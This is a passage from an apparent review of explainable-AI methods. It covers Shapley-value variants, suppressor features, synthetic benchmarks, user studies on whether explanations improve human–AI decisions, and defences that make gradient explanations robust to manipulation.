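A further problem with images is that explanations tend to highlight whatever is visually conspicuous, according to *Feature salience* (2026). Haufe and colleagues report that this happens whether or not the conspicuous feature carries information about the target, and even if the feature was absent during training.

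Explanations can create false leads in scientific discovery. If a model predicts a neurological disease and a heat map of its prediction highlights a brain region, researchers will probably discuss that region as a correlate or cause of the disease. But the model may be using the region only to cancel noise from another one.

Taking an explanation as advice about what to change is even riskier. In the two-feature example, the smallest change that reverses the model's decision always alters both features, and alters feature 2 slightly more. Neither change affects the target *y*, because *y* influences feature 1 and not the other way round. In an intensive care unit, doctors who followed such advice might change a reading without helping the patient.

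### The case for staying true to the model

A good reply to all this is that the explanation is supposed to describe the model, and the model does use feature 2. If a clerk enters the wrong value for feature 2, the output changes. A method that gave it a score of zero would hide this.

A developer may also need to know about the dependence. If the two kinds of noise were uncorrelated at another hospital, the same model would subtract noise unrelated to feature 1. Its accuracy would fall to about 81%, worse than using feature 1 alone. The developer could learn of this risk from an explanation that credits feature 2.

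Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. For most uses, they prefer an explanation that is true to the model, because most people want to explain the model itself. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, whatever the true causes of default are.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compared two kinds of Shapley value, one true to the model and one true to the data, on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. The study trained a linear model to predict defaults and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. It then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model. This result was almost guaranteed, because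 in a linear model that kind of Shapley value is exactly the change in the score when a feature is replaced with its mean.

Haufe and colleagues don't deny that models use suppressors, and they accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses. A developer who wants to remove unused features, for instance, needs a list of everything the model uses. They object when people take such a list as information about diseases, genes or job performance. Both sides could therefore accept "the model needs sex to interpret the marker", which is more informative than "sex was important".

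### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The technical form of the dispute concerns how to treat features that are still unknown at some step of the Shapley calculation. There are two common choices for *v*(*S*), the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

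Suppose one step of the calculation includes the patient's age, 60, but not the patient's blood pressure. The marginal version, which the earlier hospital calculation used, fills in blood pressures from the whole reference population, while the conditional version uses only those of 60-year-olds. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same values. Chen and colleagues call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational.

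Each version has a known drawback. Like a deletion test, the marginal version can run the model on combinations of values that no real person has. The conditional version can credit a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The conditional version still credited body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with features that were. They point out that this could help an auditor check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

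Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal version is the right one. The SHAP software used marginal values as an approximation of the conditional values specified in its underlying theory. In their view, researchers who tried to improve the approximation were therefore making SHAP worse. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

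Since people describe conditional values as true to the data, one might expect them to give a suppressor nothing. They don't. Here is the calculation for the two-feature model when both features equal 1:

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Average output, only feature 1 known | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Average output, only feature 2 known | −0.71 | 0 |
| Output, both known | −0.01 | −0.01 |
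| Shapley value of feature 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | −0.71 | −0.32 |

In the conditional version, learning feature 2 first changes nothing, as it should. But learning it after feature 1 lowers the average output from 0.63 to −0.01, because feature 2 shows that much of feature 1 was probably noise. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so feature 2 gets half that drop.

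Conditional values can still be useful for discovery. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes that the model did not use.

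The researchers did about as well by using marginal values with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that conditional values are also harder to get right, because they require first estimating how the features depend on each other.

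Martin and Haufe propose a third version, which uses knowledge of what causes what. When it measures the importance of breakfast, it treats the glucose level as if someone had set it by hand, rather than as an observation. Breakfast would then reveal nothing about diabetes, so it gets zero importance. Glucose still gets credit, including for the extra precision that comes from knowing about breakfast. This version also credits both features when the target is their product.

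In another simulated example, ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes, although it raised the risk in the data. The new version gave the correct sign. But the method requires a diagram of the causes, which is rarely available, and it isn't suitable for images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. It is also slow, because it has to fit two models for each feature and each set of other features.

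### Building data with planted answers

Real data seldom include a known correct explanation to test against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that an outline of the bird in a photograph can't serve as one, because the model may have recognised the species from the background. Researchers therefore make artificial data for which they know the correct explanation.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses a simple test for explanations of tabular data. It generates 5,000 rows with 20 features and calculates the target from the first five, leaving the other 15 as noise. In the linear version, a formula gives the correct share of each of the five features for every row. A good explanation should match these shares and assign nothing to the noise features. But noise that is independent of the useful features cannot act as a suppressor, so a method can pass this test and still fail on the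 breakfast example.

In their 2021 study, Wilming and colleagues planted suppressors deliberately, in images of 8 × 8 pixels. They added three parts together:

- a signal in the upper left and lower left, whose sign gave the image's class
- a distractor of random strength in the upper left and upper right
- correlated noise everywhere

The upper right contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, including zero, and trained linear classifiers on them.

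Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a pixel with signal above a pixel without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right, but LIME and permutation importance stayed at around 0.6. SHAP had a moderate score, while Pattern and a few related methods were close to 1. Permutation importance gave the useless upper right much more credit than the lower left, which contained only signal.

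Pattern's success is less impressive than it looks, because in these data it estimates exactly what the researchers planted. Someone who wants explanations to be faithful to the model would also say that LIME was penalised for a correct answer, since the classifiers did use the upper right.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used harder problems. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64 × 64 pixel images, with 40,000 images per dataset. In one problem the blocks had fixed positions, in another their positions and rotations varied between images, and in a third the class depended on the combination of both blocks. The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or real photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels near a block can act as suppressors. They tested 16 explanation methods on three types of model, each with an average accuracy of at least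 80%.

No method was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on plain noise, as the researchers had predicted. On smoothed noise with moving blocks, an edge detector that never used the model beat nearly all the methods. Methods related to Pattern did best when the class depended on both blocks, but worse when the blocks moved. Explanation quality also varied widely between models that classified the images about equally well.

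One score was the share of total importance that fell on the blocks. It doesn't penalise an explanation when the model uses only part of a block, but it still counts any use of the background as a mistake.

### Planting an answer about the model

Some researchers instead define the right answer by what the trained model does. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a collection of cartoon birds. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines its species. The researchers measure how much the wings matter to a model by removing them and recording how far the model's output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so this test avoids the main weakness of ordinary deletion tests, which is that they show the model images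 unlike those it was trained on.

They extend the idea to black-and-white silhouettes, time series made by tracing a bird's outline, and tables. Their time-series model scored 0.63 out of 1 for classification, but this doesn't matter for the test because the right answer is what the model uses, even if the model is wrong. They tested nine methods and report significant limitations.

This right answer also depends on how the researchers choose to measure importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, both get zero, whereas Shapley values would share the credit. For tabular data, the researchers lower a feature by one step out of a hundred and record the change in output. This is almost the same as computing the gradient, so a low score for SHAP may only show that SHAP measures something different.

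### Whether planted data resemble real data

These tests use artificial tasks, such as cartoon birds and hidden blocks, for which nobody needs explanations in practice. Clark and colleagues admit that their tests may not reflect real settings and could lead people to reject a method that is good enough for real use. They also made the moving blocks unusually conspicuous, because the models could not find them otherwise. Wilming and colleagues (2023) add that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. It is unclear what score a feature should get if it carries a little signal and a lot of shared noise.

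Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are common in real data, but they support this with plausible examples rather than a count, so it is hard to say how often explanations mislead people in this way. Some tests are more realistic, such as one that adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, but the researchers still decide what the lesions look like.

Tests on planted data are much better at exposing a method's faults than at showing that it works. If a method credits the wrong feature in a problem with two features and a perfect model, its users can't assume that a feature it credits is related to the target. A method that passes the test may still fail on real records, where dozens of features are correlated.

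A hospital can partly check for suppressors in its own records. If an explanation credits a feature that surprises the doctors, they can find out:

1. whether the feature is associated with the disease on its own
2. whether it is associated with other features in the model
3. whether a model trained without it predicts worse

If the answers are no, yes and yes, the feature is probably a suppressor. If they are no, no and yes, it more likely matters in combination with another feature. For the blood marker, comparing healthy men with healthy women would directly show the difference in normal levels.

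## Testing whether explanations help people

Even if an explanation matches the model and assigns no importance to suppressors, a doctor who reads it may make worse decisions than one who sees only the model's output, for example because a convincing list of reasons makes wrong advice harder to reject. Researchers have to observe people to find out whether this happens.

### Three levels of evaluation

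Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide tests of explanations into three levels:

| Level | People and task | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | intended users on the real task, or part of it | doctors diagnose patients | whether the explanation helps with that task |
| Human-grounded | lay people on a simplified task | volunteers predict a model's output | whether people can understand this kind of explanation |
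| Functionally grounded | no people | counting the rules in a model | whether the explanation has a property that should make it useful |

Tests without people, such as deletion tests, cost little, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once human experiments have validated the measure.

Studies that use simplified tasks don't need expensive experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out which change to the input would change that output. But simplifying the task may remove something important, such as time pressure at the bedside. Testing explanations on the real task gives the strongest evidence. For these tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

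### What researchers measure

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviews 73 papers that describe 77 user studies. About half of the papers tested the real task with its intended users. The studies measured 30 qualities. Trust in the system was the most common, in 46 studies, followed by understanding of the system in 31 and satisfaction with the explanation in 22. Only 20 studies measured how well people did the task. The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which probably inflated the counts for trust and understanding.

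The studies are also hard to compare. Only 19 of the 73 papers shared an evaluation framework with another paper in the sample. Four used the same satisfaction questionnaire, but all four changed it. Kim and colleagues therefore found no clear answer to whether explanations are better than none.

The choice of measure matters because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another:

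| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | ask people to rate the explanation | people may like a wrong explanation |
| Trust | ask people, or record how often they follow advice | following advice helps only if it is right |
| Predicting the output | ask what the model will say | people may predict a mistake without recognising it as one |
| Catching errors | include cases where the model is wrong | someone who rejects all advice catches every error |
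| Joint accuracy | compare person and model together with each alone | gains and losses can cancel out |

Researchers often measure trust by asking people, but people don't always act on the trust they report. A measure of behaviour is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

If someone values a flat at $800,000, learns that the model's estimate is $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, the weight is 0.5.

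Joint accuracy is the measure closest to what a hospital cares about, but it can hide overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice too readily. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. Without explanations, doctors accept 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so they get 86 cases right. With explanations, they accept 76 of the correct recommendations but reject only 10 of the wrong ones. They still get 86 cases right, but four more patients receive a wrong decision because their doctors accepted advice they would have rejected without explanations.

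### Transparent models and unusual flats

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same flats and nearly identical predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

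To test whether people catch a model's errors, the researchers included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet of floor space, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Its estimate for this flat was therefore much too high.

| Experiment | People | Easiest model to predict | Followed the clear two-feature model more than the eight-feature black box? | Correcting the large error when the weights were visible |
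|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | two visible weights | no | worse |
| 2. Typical US prices | 750 | two visible weights | no | worse |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | not tested | no | no difference |
| 4. Warning about odd flats | 800 | not tested | not tested | worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Participants could predict the model more easily when they saw its two weights, but they didn't follow it more closely, even though on ordinary flats they would have done better to accept its predictions unchanged. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates were just as far from its predictions as from the black box's.

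Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation. But such a message practically tells people where to look, so it would probably help whatever the cause. In the third experiment, participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, which may have made them study the flats more closely.

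The researchers suggest asking users for their own judgement first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. Their results come from lay people using one simple model. They don't contradict the pneumonia example, where experts with plenty of time found a dangerous pattern by inspecting the model's terms, because finding a fault before a model is used is a different task from noticing it during the twelfth decision in a row.

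### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Many early studies found that people make better decisions with an AI and its explanations than on their own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these studies the AI alone usually did better than both. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people identified 51% correctly on their own and about 75% with help, while the AI alone got 87% right. Anything that makes people agree more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are will improve their score, even a bad explanation.

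Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. The main comparison was between workers who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence and workers who also saw an explanation.

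For beer reviews, unaided workers got 82% right and the AI 84%. Workers who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation got 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks. Explanations written by a researcher didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so the problem wasn't just the quality of LIME, the method that generated the automatic explanations for the reviews.

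On the beer and logic tasks, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation increased accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. The researchers also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed that advice less often but didn't become more accurate overall, since someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

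The satisfaction results were again different. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw the researcher-written version of these adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

In more recent experiments, explanations also changed people's behaviour without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation affected how often people followed an AI's predictions, but found no significant effect on people's accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study with pattern puzzles, recorded people's answers after they saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw its explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 34% when the AI was wrong and went from 65% to 62% when it was right.

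*Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, an experiment with 200 people, suggests why the average effect can be so small. Explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI, but they also increased trust in its competence and made people assign it more responsibility, both of which were associated with more harmful reliance. The evidence for this indirect effect is weaker because the experiment randomised explanations, not trust.

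### Data scientists and their tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined whether two tools, SHAP and software for additive models, helped data scientists find common problems in data and models. The researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that machine learning practitioners can like tools they misunderstand.

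In a later experiment, described in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave some of 119 practitioners access to interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear chart may make them feel that they can stop looking. A bank that asks its data scientists to check a model with SHAP should therefore also test whether they can find deliberately planted faults.

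### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments by expressing each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants vary. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

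To isolate the effect of explanations, one has to compare people who see them with people who see only the AI's output. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made this comparison for tasks with right and wrong answers, using 33 studies from 27 articles:

| Comparison | Participants | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
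| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 means that a random person with AI and explanations scores higher than a random person without help about 64% of the time. A gain of 0.09 corresponds to about 52.5%, close to the 50% expected with no gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's predictions.

Even 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, such as those with properly documented random assignment, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Feature attributions did slightly better than examples and counterfactual explanations, but the differences could be due to chance. However, Haag's "AI alone" groups include some people who saw the AI's confidence and some who didn't, and an average near zero can hide useful explanations. *Explainable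 AI improves task performance* (2024), for example, reports a benefit.

The same explanation format can suit one task and not another. Kim and colleagues describe interviews in which insurance fraud investigators said that a list of important features wasn't enough, because they needed to combine the facts into a plausible story of fraud. Staff who approved loans didn't raise this problem, probably because their job already involved checking factors one by one.

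Feedback might also affect whether explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the data collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 of the 74 studies they counted had told participants the right answer after each case. People working with an AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when they had explanations without this feedback, and 0.30 better when they had both, although the interval for the second result ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when an AI's explanation indicates a good recommendation.

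This is a promising hypothesis, but none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a counterexample. Its participants received feedback after every case and did better than the AI alone, both with and without explanations. In hospitals, feedback is often slow or missing. For example, a doctor may not learn for years whether a high-risk patient fell ill.

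### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but carries no information. If a hospital tells a patient "we flagged you because our model found that you should be flagged", the patient learns only that they were flagged. Like a placebo in a drug trial, a placebic explanation lets researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given an explanation at all.

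*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, November 2025) included a comparison group that received placebic explanations, which give no useful information. Online participants solved up to ten practice chess puzzles, then up to five test puzzles without help. The puzzles involved forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. After a wrong move in practice, all participants saw the recommended move. One group got no reason for it, another got a placebic reason such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third got useful information, for example that a pawn forks the king and rook. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

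Scores were higher for puzzles solved quickly and in few moves:

| Group | Practice score | Test score | People in the filtered test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | 20 |
| Placebic explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 | 25 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 | 25 |

During practice, the group given placebic explanations did significantly better than the group given none. In the test, the group given useful explanations did significantly better than the placebic group, but not significantly better than the group given no explanations.

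Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the data don't support the abstract's suggestion that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality. The data also don't prove that useful and placebic explanations are equally satisfying. With 32 and 35 people answering the survey in those groups, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. The test results are also fragile, because the researchers removed 163 of 371 test attempts for being unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, and explanations may have affected who finished.

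The study still shows why comparing an explanation only with no explanation can mislead. If it had ended after the practice puzzles, it would have found that the placebic explanation "This move is the most advantageous" improved performance. A placebic group controls for the presence of an extra message, so if people do better with the real explanation than with the placebo, that is better evidence that its content helped. Researchers also need a group without explanations, since an explanation could outperform a placebo merely because the placebo wastes people's time.

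### Clinical trials instead of explanations

Some critics argue that medicine should rely on trials of AI systems rather than explanations. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as one of seven criticisms. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised trials have shown that they work. On this view, a black box that improves patients' health in a trial is good enough, and demanding explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate model. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites a similar argument that thorough validation is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

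Ghassemi and colleagues argue that explanations may help with a model as a whole but not with individual patients. Doctors often can't tell whether the explanation for one case makes sense, so they have to rely on intuition.

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but they consider the choice between the two a false one. They give several reasons for having both:

- Drugs are a poor comparison. Only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail.
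- Trials are slow and expensive, often involve unrepresentative patients, and can become outdated quickly. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial starts.
- A highlighted patch of an X-ray may be ambiguous, but a named feature such as glucose has a clear meaning. If an explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, the doctor can overrule it.
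- People also misuse statistical significance tests, and the remedy is better training and design, not abolition.

The pneumonia case makes the argument about discarding models early persuasive, but this argument supports giving explanations to developers, not necessarily to doctors at the bedside. Developers must also be able to interpret the explanations correctly, or they may discard a good model because it uses a suppressor variable.

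Experiments can test whether explanations help doctors catch more errors, and the results so far are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice had the desirable effect of lowering clinicians' trust in the AI.

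*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also from 2026, reports more positive results, with 23 of 34 studies finding better diagnoses. But many of these compared doctors before and after they received help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that included explanations. Such a comparison can't show how much the AI's prediction alone would have helped.

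The critics' standard therefore applies to explanations too. If a hospital compares its current practice with an AI that gives explanations, it learns whether the combination works, but not whether the explanations contribute. To learn that, it would need another group of doctors who use the same AI without the explanations.

### A minimal study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether SHAP explanations help its doctors use a risk model. A minimal study could look like this:

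1. Task: doctors assess past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows but the doctors don't. They record their own judgement, then see the model's advice and make a final decision. The first judgement shows how well they do alone.
2. Comparison groups: the hospital randomly assigns doctors to see the advice and its confidence, the same plus a placebic explanation, or the same plus the SHAP explanation.
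3. Outcome: the main measure is the share of correct final decisions. The hospital also reports this separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, and compares each group with the model alone.
4. Feedback: doctors learn the outcomes during the study only if they would also learn them quickly in practice.

The cases should include the model's errors at about their normal rate, or doctors may become more suspicious of the model than they would be at work. For a model that is 84% accurate, that means eight errors in 50 cases.

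The sample size depends on the smallest gain worth having. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{21}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the gain in standard deviations. This gives a 90% chance of detecting a real gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The SHAP group has to beat two other groups, and 90% for each comparison guarantees at least 80% for both.

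| Gain (*d*) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 336 |
| 0.09 (Haag's average) | about 2,600 |

If doctors' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of eight percentage points and the hospital wants a gain of at least two points, *d* is 0.25 and the study needs 1,008 doctors. The studies with experts that Kim and colleagues reviewed had 24 participants on average, far too few to detect such a gain reliably. The study would need considerably fewer doctors if each worked under all three conditions, with different patients and in random order. But what doctors learn from the SHAP explanations may affect their later decisions without explanations.

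The hospital should write down what counts as failure before it collects any data. With 336 doctors per group, the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the observed gain. The explanation has failed if SHAP's observed gain over either comparison group is less than 0.8 points, because the whole interval is then below the two points the hospital wanted. It has also failed if doctors accept clearly more wrong advice than the hospital decided in advance to tolerate. Observed gains above 1.2 points over both groups would show that the explanation helps, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

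## Protecting explanations from manipulation and data leaks

The checks described so far rely on everyone involved being honest. But a bank may want its lending model to look fairer than it is, and a competitor may request explanations so it can copy the model. An explanation that passes every laboratory test can therefore still mislead people or reveal information that the bank and its customers want to keep private.

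### Who might interfere

Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024. They distinguish between attacks on explanations and attacks that use explanations to get at something else, such as the model or private data. Three kinds of people could be responsible:

| Who | What they can reach | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | an input on its way to the model, or a stored report | to mislead the reader, or learn about the person in the report |
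| Model's owner | the model, the explanation method and often the data shown to auditors | to make an unfair model look fair |
| Recipient of explanations | outputs and explanations for inputs of their choice | to copy the model, or find out whose records trained it |

Most of the manipulations that Pachl and colleagues found require knowledge of the model's weights and the explanation method, so insiders can carry them out more easily than outsiders. Copying a model or identifying training records often requires only permission to send queries. Explanations can also help someone fool the model, because they show which features to alter.

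Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, examined 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation. The attacker can request it from a service, work it out from the model's ordinary outputs, get hold of a report written for somebody else, use inside access, or download a simplified copy of the model that the owner published. Switching off the explanation service therefore blocks only the first.

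### Why an explanation can change when the output does not

Researchers have shown that changes to an image too small for people to notice can redraw its saliency map while barely affecting the model's output. Pachl and colleagues point out that the highlighted region on a CT scan could move while the diagnosis stays the same, which might lead a radiologist to biopsy the wrong place.

A gradient-based explanation can reverse between two nearly identical inputs even when the model's output stays the same. Suppose a hospital rescales age and blood pressure to run from 0 to 1 and uses the larger of the two as its risk score. A patient with an age of 0.70 and a pressure of 0.69 scores 0.70. The gradient is 1 for age and 0 for pressure, because a small change in age would move the score and a small change in pressure would not. A patient with an age of 0.69 and a pressure of 0.70 also scores 0.70,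 but the gradient is now 0 for age and 1 for pressure.

Both explanations are correct, because the model's surface has a crease where age equals pressure and slopes in a different direction on each side. Many neural networks have many such creases because they use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. The output therefore changes gradually, but its gradient is constant on each piece and changes abruptly at the edges.

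Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a limit on how far a gradient explanation can move:

$$\text{change in explanation} \le \text{maximum curvature} \times \text{distance moved}$$

A crease has unlimited curvature, so for a ReLU network the formula sets no useful limit. One remedy is to replace ReLU with Softplus, a rounded version whose setting β determines how sharply it bends. The curvature of Softplus is at most β/4. In the hospital's model, this rounds off the crease:

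| Model | Score of both patients | Gradient for age, first patient | Gradient for age, second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp crease | 0.700 | 1 | 0 |
| Rounded, β = 100 | 0.703 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Rounded, β = 10 | 0.764 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

With β = 10, the curvature is at most 2.5. The gap between age and pressure differs by 0.02 between the two patients, so the gradient for age can change by at most 0.05, which is the change shown in the table. But the score has also risen from 0.700 to 0.764, so the hospital's steadier explanation describes a different model from the original.

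### Training models for steadier explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues combined three ways of reducing curvature during training: Softplus units, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a direct penalty on curvature. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added random noise to the 10,000 test images. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the brightness range. They then measured how strongly each explanation correlated with the one for the clean image:

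| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Network trained for low curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

LRP, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, was already stable. Moderate weight decay also made the network more accurate, but strong weight decay or too large a penalty on curvature sharply reduced accuracy. These tests used random noise, which is easier to withstand than a change designed to do damage.

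Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the most damaging small change to each image. Their measure of sensitivity is 0 if the explanation can't be moved and about 2 if it can be reversed. A value of 0.61 means turning its direction by roughly 36 degrees, and 0.10 by about 6. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on photographs in ten classes:

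| Defence | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | normal |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | normal |
| Smooth units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | normal |
| Penalty on curvature | 84% | 0.11 | about four times normal |
| Training on deliberately altered images | 78% | 0.21 | extra passes through the network |
| Seeking weights where small changes matter little | 79% | 0.30 | extra passes through the network |
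| Larger steps during training | 83% | 0.10 | normal |

Replacing a trained network's units with smooth ones made its explanations perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance on a ten-class task. Stability alone is therefore not enough to judge a defence.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose larger training steps, nearly as large as training can tolerate. Such training tends to end in flatter regions, and they prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input. This method needs the least computation of the options in the table that improve both columns. But the sensitivity varied widely between images, and for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, it fell only from 0.11 to 0.07. The benefit often does not extend to explanations based on attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine parts of its input. The experiments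 also used small datasets and networks trained from scratch, so it is unclear how well the method works for large, pretrained models.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) leaves the curvature alone and instead widens the gaps between feature scores during training. A slight change can swap the ranks of the top two features if they score 0.50 and 0.49, but is much less likely to do so if they score 0.60 and 0.30.

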